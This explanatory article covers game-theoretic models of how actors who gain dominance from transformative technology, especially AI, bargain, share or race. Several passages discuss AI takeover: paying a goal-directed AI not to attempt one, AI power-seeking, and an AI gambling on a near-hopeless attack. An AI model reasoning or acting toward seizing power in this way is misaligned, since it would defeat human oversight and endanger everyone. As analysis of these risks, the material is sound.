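# Coalition bargaining among actors who gain dominance from transformative technology

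## Dominance, coalitions and the basic bargaining problem

Coalition bargaining over transformative technology is the problem of how states, firms or other groups divide power when a new technology could let some of them control everyone else. Most of the tools for analysing it come from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The rest come from the branch of international relations that studies why states go to war when they could have settled. The main historical case is nuclear weapons, and the main present one is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), since several companies and governments want systems that outperform people at most or all mental work. A party that gained such control, alone or with partners, would have to decide whether to share it, and its partners would have to decide whether to believe its promises.

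### The main terms

A transformative technology is one that changes the distribution of wealth and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers on AI often make this comparison. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to build superhuman AI, describe transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a transition need not produce a single winner. Katzke and Futerman expect that other states could keep rough military parity with the leader if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did.

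Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger idea. It means a lead large enough that its holder could control all others if it chose to. Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined it as an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Earlier, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he considered an agency that gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and then uses that lead to stop anyone from catching up. The result might be a singleton, his word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic whose members still disagree about nearly everything.

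The newsletter essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes political will in its definition, on the ground that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. That is reasonable for ranking weapons but less helpful for asking whether winners would share, because it settles part of the answer in advance. Here, "decisive strategic advantage" therefore refers only to ability, not to the will to use it. The essay's point about treaties matters more for coalitions, because an enforceable treaty that set up a joint AI project could give the advantage to the leaders of several countries collectively.

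Those countries would form a winning coalition, a group with enough combined power to impose its will on everyone outside it. The members, or partners, of most interest are those that the others could push aside after victory.

### Rivals, leaders and joint winners

Writers on dominance often treat as one three situations that call for different arguments. One is a contest that nobody leads yet, in which any party might win or lose. Each party can still hurt the others and, because it might lose, has reason to care how the loser will fare. The parties bargain over how fast to go, how much risk to run and what the eventual winner will owe the rest.

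*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a case where the United States obtains powerful AI well before anyone else. Its adversaries may then fear for their survival as states, and that fear might lead one to attack before the technology is ready. The United States therefore needs a way to make a credible commitment, meaning a pledge about its future conduct that adversaries believe it will keep.

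Once a coalition has won, the danger to each partner comes from the other partners. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with 100 people who hold equal shares of the economy. If larger blocs grow faster, 51 of them can form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Whether the 51 would hold together depends on who gains by splitting off and what stops them.

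Even if no state would ever trust a rival with sole control of superhuman AI, three partners with joint control might trust one another, because two of them may still be able to punish the third.

### The one-period bargaining model

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell sets out a simple model of bargaining between states that can resort to force. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting also destroys a share *d* of the territory's value, whoever wins. The expected payoff from fighting is therefore *p*(1 − *d*) for A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) for B. These are their fallback payoffs, which each can expect if they reach no agreement.

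B makes a single offer. Suppose that A would rather fight than live with the present division, since otherwise it has no threat to make. A will accept anything from *p*(1 − *d*) upward. That figure is its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that A values exactly as much as the gamble of war. If B concedes exactly that much, B keeps 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). Subtracting what B would have got by fighting gives

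1 − *p*(1 − *d*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = *d*.

So B gains *d* by conceding, the whole of what war would have destroyed. With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1 the possibilities look like this:

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight (average result) | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| B concedes A's minimum | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| They split the saving evenly | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| A takes the whole saving | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

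Any division that gives A between 0.63 and 0.73 is at least as good as war for both sides. This is the bargaining range, and its width is always *d*. In the second row, B keeps the whole saving from avoiding war only because it makes the only offer. If each state started with half the territory, B would have to hand over 0.13 but would still end up 0.10 better off than if it had fought.

In the model, a deal always exists, but it may be very bad for B. A decisive strategic advantage here means a *p* close to 1 and a *d* close to 0, because its holder is nearly sure to win and loses little in winning. With *p* = 0.99 and *d* = 0.01, A gets about 0.98 by fighting, so it will leave B at most 0.02, and B cannot get more through threats alone.

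### Why anyone fights

If fighting always wastes something, there is always a deal that both sides would prefer to it. Powell calls the question of why anyone still fights, or spends resources on dominating the rest, the inefficiency puzzle. One standard answer is private information. Side A knows its own strength better than side B does and has reason to exaggerate it, so B takes a chance on a low offer, which A rejects if it is strong. The other standard answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop it. Powell treats disputes over a prize that can't be divided as commitment problems too. The sides could draw lots for the prize, weighted by their chances in war, if the winner could rely on the loser to honour the result.

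Powell doubts that private information is a sufficient explanation for war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become surer of what would satisfy Hitler and had concluded that it was unwilling to concede it. Powell's own explanation is that large, rapid shifts in power stop promises from being credible.

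### What makes an agreement hold

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either favourite is an equilibrium, because whoever left would drink alone. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. If there were a third shop that both friends disliked, they could get stuck there too, as long as each expected the other to be there and preferred company to good coffee.

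Moving together to either favourite would then be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Replacing war with the even split in the table is another, since each side gains 0.05. The inefficiency puzzle is why parties fail to make Pareto improvements.

An outside party enforces a binding agreement, as a court enforces a commercial contract. A self-enforcing agreement has no outside enforcer and lasts because each party, or each subgroup able to break it, would do worse by breaking it. A plan among friends to meet at a particular shop is self-enforcing, while a loan between strangers usually is not. States have no court that can compel the strong among them to keep agreements. Members of a coalition that has overcome everyone outside it are in an even worse position, because the coalition has removed the outsiders who might have sided with a cheated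 member.

A small example shows the difficulty. Three partners, A, B and C (not Powell's two states), have powers of 3, 4 and 5 and build a transformative technology together on C's territory. Their combined power of 12 is enough to dominate everyone else, so they are a winning coalition. Any two of them outweigh the third (7 against 5, 8 against 4, 9 against 3). Assume that each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its power and that fighting, as before, destroys a tenth of the prize. If A and B joined forces against C, C would win with probability 5/12, and its expected payoff would be 0.375 of the original prize. C should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 0.375 to such a fight.

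The bargain is guaranteed only as long as A and B's combined power of 7 exceeds C's power of 5, and the machines are on C's territory, under C's guard. If C seized them on the day they began to work, its power might rise above 5. A and B can foresee this before they contribute anything. C also has to worry that A and B will combine against it first.

### Is a decisive advantage attainable?

All of this assumes that somebody can win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as arguing that a lead of a few months could be enough and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Such a short lead could be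 enough because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, the better AI speeds it up further, and a small gap becomes a huge one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental task.) They suggest that outright dominance may require a lead of many levels of AI capability, such as level 30 against rivals' level 15, whereas proponents of racing seem to assume that one level is enough. Rivals could prevent so wide a gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The paper puts AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level keeps out the best efforts of a well-resourced state. Rivals could also sabotage a data centre or fire missiles at it. Leads may shrink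 even without theft or force, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites gains in computing efficiency as perhaps the most important reason AI advantages erode quickly.

A lasting lead may still be unusable. Katzke and Futerman argue that superhuman AI gives a decisive military advantage only if it brings a sudden leap in capability and also undermines nuclear deterrence. The second condition is hard to meet. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two analysts of AI and nuclear strategy, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even a technologically very powerful state can impose on weaker ones. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarised their view as being that a 95% effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged. Such a strike against an arsenal of 300 warheads would leave 15, enough to destroy several large cities.

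Defenders of the premise have replies to both objections. On erosion, a commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* observed that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if a leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, ideas would not reach its rivals 100 times faster to compensate. Forethought's essay itself is more cautious, arguing that a country or bloc with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have together, could outgrow everyone else without a war, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Companies eager to sell abroad would work against that effort.

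A lead in AI may grow into dominance without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models two economic blocs with gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in hardware. The follower's imitation and investment tend to close the gaps, but two feedbacks tend to widen them, since wider use generates learning that improves the AI, and better AI is used more widely. Where hardware is not the limit and the quality gap would otherwise close, the lead compounds if the product of the two feedbacks exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use close. If both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, feedbacks of 0.3 each are enough, since 0.09 is more than 0.04. In thousands of simulated runs, some leads faded and others grew to a hundredfold difference in income within 20 years. Historically, such leads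 have tended to fade. The study's newsletter companion, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, acknowledges that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A leading state could then build quickly and cheaply enough to make a disarming nuclear strike realistic, while weaker states struggled to protect their forces.

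These replies show that a lasting advantage is possible, but not that it is likely. The comparison of speeds is persuasive for ideas that spread through people. It is less persuasive for stolen weights, which transfer a whole system at once, although a fast enough leader would soon make even those obsolete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion raises the chance that no human group stays in control of the result, in which case nobody holds the advantage. Sytsma's model does not cover this risk because it assumes that the AI stays under control. Deterrence looks like the harder obstacle, because a disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their case inconclusive and lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly, which seems about right.

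How much this uncertainty matters depends on the conclusion at stake. The fear that a winner will take everything requires dominance to be nearly complete, because a party must leave others a substantial share unless it can win almost surely and with few losses. So does the search for safeguards that would work after every outside power had lost the means to retaliate. The pressure to race varies with the size of the winner's advantage. Roussel and colleagues treat that advantage as a number between 0 and 1 and find that a lower number leaves more room for a mutual pause. Preventive war requires only that rivals believe dominance is possible. Patell and Guest point out that rivals might attack the United States out of fear of its dominance even if such dominance were technically impossible. They also note that if rivals expect the lead to be temporary, promises of restraint have to last only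 until it ends. The commitment problem among A, B and C doesn't require world domination, only a project that could make C strong enough to benefit from breaking its word.

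## When sharing is worth more than taking everything

In the one-period bargaining model, two states divide a prize of fixed size, so whatever one gains the other loses. A transformative technology would also enlarge the prize, perhaps enormously, which could change how much anyone wants to fight over it. The engineer Eric Drexler made this case in a 2018 talk and later in a paper, *Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024). He uses "Paretotopian" for outcomes that leave almost everyone far better off than today.

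### Drexler's argument

Suppose technology multiplies total resources by a thousand, and each further unit is worth less to a party than the one before. Most of the benefit then comes from getting a substantial share, and turning that share into nearly everything adds little. Suppose also that trying to take nearly everything provokes resistance, which puts the substantial share at risk. A party then does best by aiming for a division that the others will regard as reasonably fair.

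When one party takes most of the total, the other can still gain if the total grows enough. If two parties hold 1 unit each and the total grows by half, to 3, a party that takes 90% leaves the other with 0.3, less than it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold, to 2,000, the same split leaves the other with 200. Drexler notes that world output has grown at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, a 50% rise takes about 12 years, and a thousandfold rise, which no government has ever had to plan for, takes about 200.

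One of the parties can now accept half of the 2,000 units or try to grab 90% of them, which is 1,800. If the grab fails, the party is left with the 1 unit it started with. Under logarithmic utility, a common way to represent diminishing value, every tenfold increase is worth the same. Half the total is three tenfold steps above the starting point, and 1,800 units is 3.26 steps above it. A grab that succeeds with probability *p* is therefore worth 3.26*p* steps on average, which is better than accepting half only if *p* is above about 92%. Under linear utility, where every unit is worth the same, the grab is better if 1,800*p* + (1 − *p*) is more than 1,000, so the threshold is about 56%.

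| Total after growth | Half | 90% | Grab pays above (logarithmic) | Grab pays above (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 41% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 92% | 56% |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,800,000 | 96% | 56% |

Growth alone raises the linear threshold only to 56%. All further restraint comes from diminishing value. A worse outcome from failure also raises the threshold, but mainly on the logarithmic curve. If a failed grab left the party with 0.01 instead of 1, the logarithmic threshold in the middle row would rise to 95%, while the linear one would hardly change. A grab that risked disaster for both sides would be less attractive on either curve.

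Diminishing value makes agreement easier, but it doesn't make the agreement fair. Suppose the parties fight at even odds, and the winner gets all 2,000 units while the loser keeps 1. A party with logarithmic utility values that gamble at only about 45 units, its certainty equivalent. The bargaining range therefore runs from about 45 units to 1,955, and diminishing value alone doesn't lead to an even split. Drexler expects greed to meet resistance, but diminishing value also makes resistance less attractive. A party offered 200 units has to be more than 77% sure of securing its half before resistance is worth the risk of ending up with 1, so an opponent that understood this could demand a lot.

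### When success is nearly certain

The table repeats the calculation as one side becomes stronger and gives the smallest settlement that a party would accept instead of fighting for all 2,000 units.

| Chance of winning everything | Smallest acceptable settlement (logarithmic) | Smallest acceptable settlement (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 935 | 1,800 |
| 99% | 1,854 | 1,980 |
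| 99.9% | 1,985 | 1,998 |

The two curves give very different answers at even odds but nearly the same answer at a 99.9% chance of success. If success is certain, 2,000 units are worth more than 1,000 on any curve that keeps rising, however slowly. Drexler's argument therefore gives rivals a good reason for restraint when they don't know who will win, and it supports the insurance agreements they might sign in advance, but it gives a secure winner no reason to share.

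Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, reach the same limit by asking what humans would have to pay an AI with its own goals not to attempt a takeover. If the AI values resources linearly and a takeover has a 50% chance of success, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. The paper therefore proposes training AIs to have a utility function that flattens out completely, so that beyond a certain wealth, further resources are worth almost nothing to them. In its main example, an offer of about $394 is enough for an AI that thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay.

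As the chance of a successful takeover approaches the chance of being paid, the payment needed to prevent an attempt rises without limit, and once the chance of success is higher, no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their scheme would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win. The same applies to a human coalition, where even a partner with very modest wants will try to take everything if it thinks it is more likely to succeed than the others are to keep their word.

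*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. It finds some truth in the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, but doubts that the idea predicts much in general, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

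### Wants that keep growing

Drexler calls the logarithm a limited guide to how quickly the value of resources diminishes. It treats a rise in someone's yearly consumption from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, though most people would care far more about the first. People's desire for personal comforts therefore seems to level off faster than the logarithm does, which helps his case.

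His other qualification is that the argument requires the parties to face, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. A thousandfold rise equals about 17 successive rises of 50%, and parties that bargained afresh at each one would face something like the top row of the first table every time. Drexler also thinks that the perceived value of an outcome depends on how much the party judging it already has. An extra 800 units look trivial to a party that has 1 and is about to have 1,000, but they are an 80% raise once it has the 1,000.

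Some evidence suggests that most people's wants are limited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Fewer than a quarter chose the highest option, $100 billion, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article on the survey from CUSP, a British research centre. Some economists objected that the survey overlooked evidence of insatiable wants, including Richard Easterlin's work on a large American study.

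Even taken at face value, the survey is limited evidence that dominant actors would settle for less than everything. It was about how much money people want for their private lives, but states and companies want resources for other reasons. Between 8% and 39% of respondents, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get, and these people tended to value power and success. People who end up in charge of a transformative technology are more likely to belong to this group than people chosen at random.

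For some wants, each additional resource is worth about as much as the last. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that a person might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more galaxies as collector's items. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible also has nearly linear values, so even generous people may not be content with a share. Most people probably have both these wants and wants that are more easily satisfied. As they get richer, they satisfy the easier ones first and spend the rest where additional resources lose value most slowly. The diminishing value that Drexler relies on may therefore be weakest at the scale of wealth he has in mind, although a party with both kinds of want would still risk losing its comforts if it tried to take everything and failed.

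Very rich people might turn to altruism once their own wants were satisfied. Their current giving is only weak evidence for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what they would earn from a 5% return on their wealth. That may be 20–50% of what they actually spend.

A party that values each further unit more than the last is an even harder case. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a 2024 forum post, Mako Yass imagines an AI that owns the whole world except one house, whose occupant has a bomb that could destroy everything. The AI attacks the house even though its chance of success is one in 80 billion. A commenter replied that such agents would nearly always gamble away their power before anyone had to bargain with them. That seems right for an AI with such an extreme utility function, but ordinary rivals can temporarily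 value resources this way when a little more strength would tip a contest in their favour.

### Status, power and fear

Some of what people want does not grow with the economy. If two parties each want to be richer than the other, a thousandfold expansion leaves them as opposed as before. Drexler thinks abundance softens this conflict somewhat, because large differences in wealth can persist while everyone lives very well. In his talk, he pictured billionaires with starships and poor people with only orbital spacecraft. He concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". One party gains control over another only by reducing the other's freedom, and more resources do not change that.

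Fear can also make a party more willing to grab everything, even if it has no taste for domination. A partner with 1,000 units may build weapons with them. Suppose a fair division carries a 10% chance that the partner later takes everything and leaves the first party with 1 unit, while a successful grab removes that danger. The fair division is then worth 2.7 tenfold steps instead of 3, and the chance of success that a party with logarithmic utility needs before it grabs drops from 92% to 83%. With a 30% chance of betrayal, it drops to 65%. The party grabs mainly for safety, because the extra 800 units add little value.

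Drexler answers that stable defence is possible even between parties with very unequal resources, so one party's wealth need not threaten another's security. He has in mind systems that are effective for defence and useless for attack. These would let states escape the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look aggressive to the other. He says the question needs further study, and much of his case depends on the answer, because without such defences, greater total wealth would give every party more to fear.

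### Trade between parties with different values

A secure winner may still have reason to leave others a share if cooperating with them gets it more of what it wants. This could happen through moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care little about in exchange for something they care about more. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority that wants a pleasant, conventional civilisation and a minority that wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy it could reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

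In such a case a winner from the majority would lose almost nothing by sharing. It would still need a reason, but mild goodwill or a small favour in return would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse think humanity should set aside a small fraction of all resources for people whose moral views are easy to satisfy, since that fraction could give them nearly the best future they can imagine.

Parties can also trade by creating a hybrid good, which serves two sets of values at once. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. In the earlier case of 2,000 units, if both parties have linear values and a hybrid good gives each 95% of what it would get by using the same resources purely for its own ends, sharing is worth the equivalent of 1,900 units to each, compared with 2,000 for taking everything.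 Trying to seize everything is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 95%, up from 50% without trade.

That is a large change for rivals with linear values, but it requires a remarkably good hybrid, and a winner that is sure of success still gains 100 units by refusing. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that good hybrids will be common among people with linear values, because the most efficient way to serve one view is likely to be very specific and nearly useless for another. Similar values can even make trade harder. For example, two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

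Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an upper limit on the gains. If two parties with linear values each control a galaxy, a perfect hybrid of what they value can at most double what each gets, because each would benefit from two galaxies instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

### Goods that everyone wants and nobody would fund alone

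Larger gains are possible if the parties share some values. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. Milton Friedman described the problem of funding such goods in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). People distressed by poverty might all be willing to help relieve it if everyone else did, but each benefits just as much when somebody else pays.

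Forethought gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy for something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or for flourishing civilisations that everybody values. Each values the private use of a galaxy a thousand times as much as using it for civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose the private use. If they all agree to use their galaxies for civilisations instead, each person benefits from a million galaxies rather than one, and is a thousand times better off even though they value each galaxy a thousandth as much.

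Forethought treats this as a powerful argument for spreading power widely, but it doesn't apply to someone who might take all million galaxies. Sole control would give that person a million galaxies of private simulations, a thousand times as much value as the agreement. Even if a failed attempt left them with nothing, trying would have a higher expected value than the agreement at any chance of success above 0.1%. The agreement benefits people who can't win alone, which excludes the would-be ruler.

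A second example from Forethought shows how a single ruler would spend. Ten billion people share $100 trillion. Each has basic wants for which extra spending soon adds little value, private projects whose value rises in proportion to spending, and a very slight concern for a common good.

| Who decides | Basic wants | Private projects | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
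| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on private projects is worth 0.025 to its owner, and a dollar spent on the common good is worth only five trillionths. But when 10 billion people act together, each person's dollar is matched by a dollar from everyone else, and the combined value to each giver is 0.05, twice the value of spending the dollar privately. This result depends on the assumed preferences. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on common goods, as many now seem to do, neither coordination nor the spread of power changes the amount spent on them. If people gain less and less from additional private spending, one ruler may spend more on common goods than a crowd acting separately, because only one person's private wants have to be met first.

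Winning coalitions are likely to be much smaller than this. Among three equal partners, joint funding beats private spending only if each partner values the common good more than a third as much as its own projects. The coalition may also fund something that only its members value. In Forethought's numbers, a nationalist does ten times better by joining a billion compatriots to fund the nation than by joining all 10 billion people to fund something universal.

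Small groups do have one advantage in getting everyone to contribute. Three partners can make a deal that takes effect only if all of them sign, and each knows that its own refusal would end it. In a large population, such a contract is too fragile because one refusal would void it. If only 90% have to sign, each person can hope that the rest will manage without them, since everyone prefers that others pay. Forethought therefore favours governments that tax.

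Forethought offers one reason that might persuade even a sole ruler to share. If the universe contains many decision-makers who reason in similar ways, a ruler who funds a widely valued good gains evidence that the others are doing so too. Few rulers are likely to find this compelling, because it requires them to accept an unusual decision theory and to believe that their choices are correlated with those of strangers they will never meet.

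### What threats could destroy

Trade works because each party knows what the others care about, but they can also use that knowledge for extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Bob, who cares deeply about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Even if she never carries out the threat, Bob may be worse off than if she had never existed.

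Carried-out threats can do great damage even if they are rare. Suppose they consume 1% of all resources. If the worst harms count as much as the best goods, the future loses about 2% of its potential value, 1% from the wasted resources and 1% from the harm. If harms count a hundred times as much, the remaining 99% of resources cannot make up for them, and the future is worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked into the subject deeply and are unsure whether any legal system could both prevent such threats and win everyone's agreement. Forethought is less worried about the effect on shared projects. A group with a common goal is easier to threaten, but Forethought expects most such groups to gain overall by their own standards.

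A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* worried that preserving both American and Chinese influence would also preserve the danger of war and threats, and preferred a single AI built jointly by the two countries. The same worry could lead a winner to decide against sharing at all, so that nobody else has enough power to threaten it. This motive would be strongest in parties that care more about preventing terrible outcomes than about achieving good ones, even if they didn't want the additional resources.

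## Racing, holding back and the risk of shared disaster

A technology that could give one party control over everyone else may also be hard to control. If its developers lose control of it, the damage affects everyone, including those who didn't build it. Slowing down would give developers time to make it safe, but each may fear that a rival will use that time to win. Whether rivals can hold back together depends on what each expects to gain by pressing ahead alone and on how bad a disaster would be.

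### Two games

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. A philosophy teacher's forum post of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, illustrates this with two states deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that alone has the weapons can take 2 from the other. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

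| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get −1, when they would have got 0 if both had refrained. Promising to refrain doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

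A Stag Hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The post's example is two states that already have nuclear weapons and must decide whether to use them. Each can retaliate after an attack, but a first strike would weaken the retaliation.

| | B refrains | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A strikes | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

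Neither state wants to attack if the other holds back, but a state that expects an attack would rather attack too, since it then gets −4 instead of −5. Both holding back and both attacking are therefore Nash equilibria, and both states prefer the first. Each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will.

### The risk at which restraint becomes possible

The same post applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*, and losing to a rival who does so is worth −*W*. With probability *q* the winner loses control, which costs everyone *D*. If nobody builds, nothing changes and everyone gets 0. A party's other expected payoffs are:

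- (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* if it builds alone
- −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* if only its rival builds
- −*qD* if both build, because equal chances of gaining and losing *W* cancel out

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium when building alone is worth less than 0. That happens when *qD* exceeds (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for *q* is 10%. The table shows one case below this threshold and one above it, with *W* = 1 and *D* = 9.

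| Chance of losing control | Both hold back | Builds alone | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

The first row is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second is a Stag Hunt. The post responds to Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was well above 50%, because building AGI and firing it are the same act. In this model, a 50% threshold is right only if the harm from disaster is no greater than the benefit of winning. AGI is itself the deterrent, so the other side doesn't need a way to retaliate.

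Just above the crossover, however, restraint is very fragile. A party should hold back only if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above (1 − *q*)*W*/*qD*. It has to be 81% sure of its rival when the risk is 12%, but only 44% sure when the risk is 20%. The post treats assurance as the hard part of any agreement, and these figures show why a risk barely above the crossover would do little to secure restraint.

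A commenter objected that *W* could be as large as *D* or larger, because disaster "just kills everyone", while winning might mean using everything in the reachable universe for one's own ends. If *W* were ten times *D*, the crossover would be at 91%. The commenter doubted that real leaders make such calculations, but noted that a leader might have a more ordinary motive, expecting fast progress to save him from dying of old age. *W* is small compared with *D* for parties whose wants level off, but may be enormous for those with linear values, so the parties that abundance satisfies most easily are also the most likely to hold back.

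The model also assumes that a lone builder is sure to succeed and that the first superintelligence settles the outcome for good. Its assumption of equal odds in a race doesn't affect the crossover, because a party that builds alone has nobody to lose to. The assumption that matters most is that *q* stays the same whether one party builds or two. A party whose rival has stopped could take more care. Suppose building alone carried a risk of 5% and a race 20%. With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, building alone would be worth 0.5, so mutual restraint would not be an equilibrium even though a race would be well past the crossover. But a party whose rival was building would do better to hold back, for a payoff of −1.4, than to join the race, for −1.8. This is the game of Chicken, in which each side wants to press ahead while the other yields.

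### What speed buys

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Enmity between the teams makes disaster more likely, and knowing more about one another's progress can too. The model assumes that a team never loses more from disaster than it would gain from victory, so it leaves out the cases in which fear of disaster would most restrain a race.

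Two later models include those cases. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that a country which accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. It gains 2, a quarter of the gap of 8. If the added risk lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 2, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it lowers it by more, keeping to the baseline together is also an equilibrium. If acceleration raised the chance of coming first only to 55%, a reduction of 0.4 would be enough to make joint restraint an equilibrium. Restraint therefore depends on how much speed improves the odds as well as on the size of the prize.

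Accelerating together remains an equilibrium in both cases, partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates as much risk as two. If so, a country cannot reduce the risk by holding back once its rival accelerates. They list this assumption among those that could change the result.

In a second version of the model, the countries also earn returns from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose that each country picks one pace and sticks to it, and that accelerating alone would bring a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, a country will choose the baseline pace only if it earns at least 0.11 more per round that way than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 1 more. Countries that think AGI is close are therefore harder to hold to an agreement. Threatening to accelerate permanently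 if another country cheats can help when AGI is far off, but only if the countries can detect cheating.

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, is more pessimistic. In its basic game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Breakthrough weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

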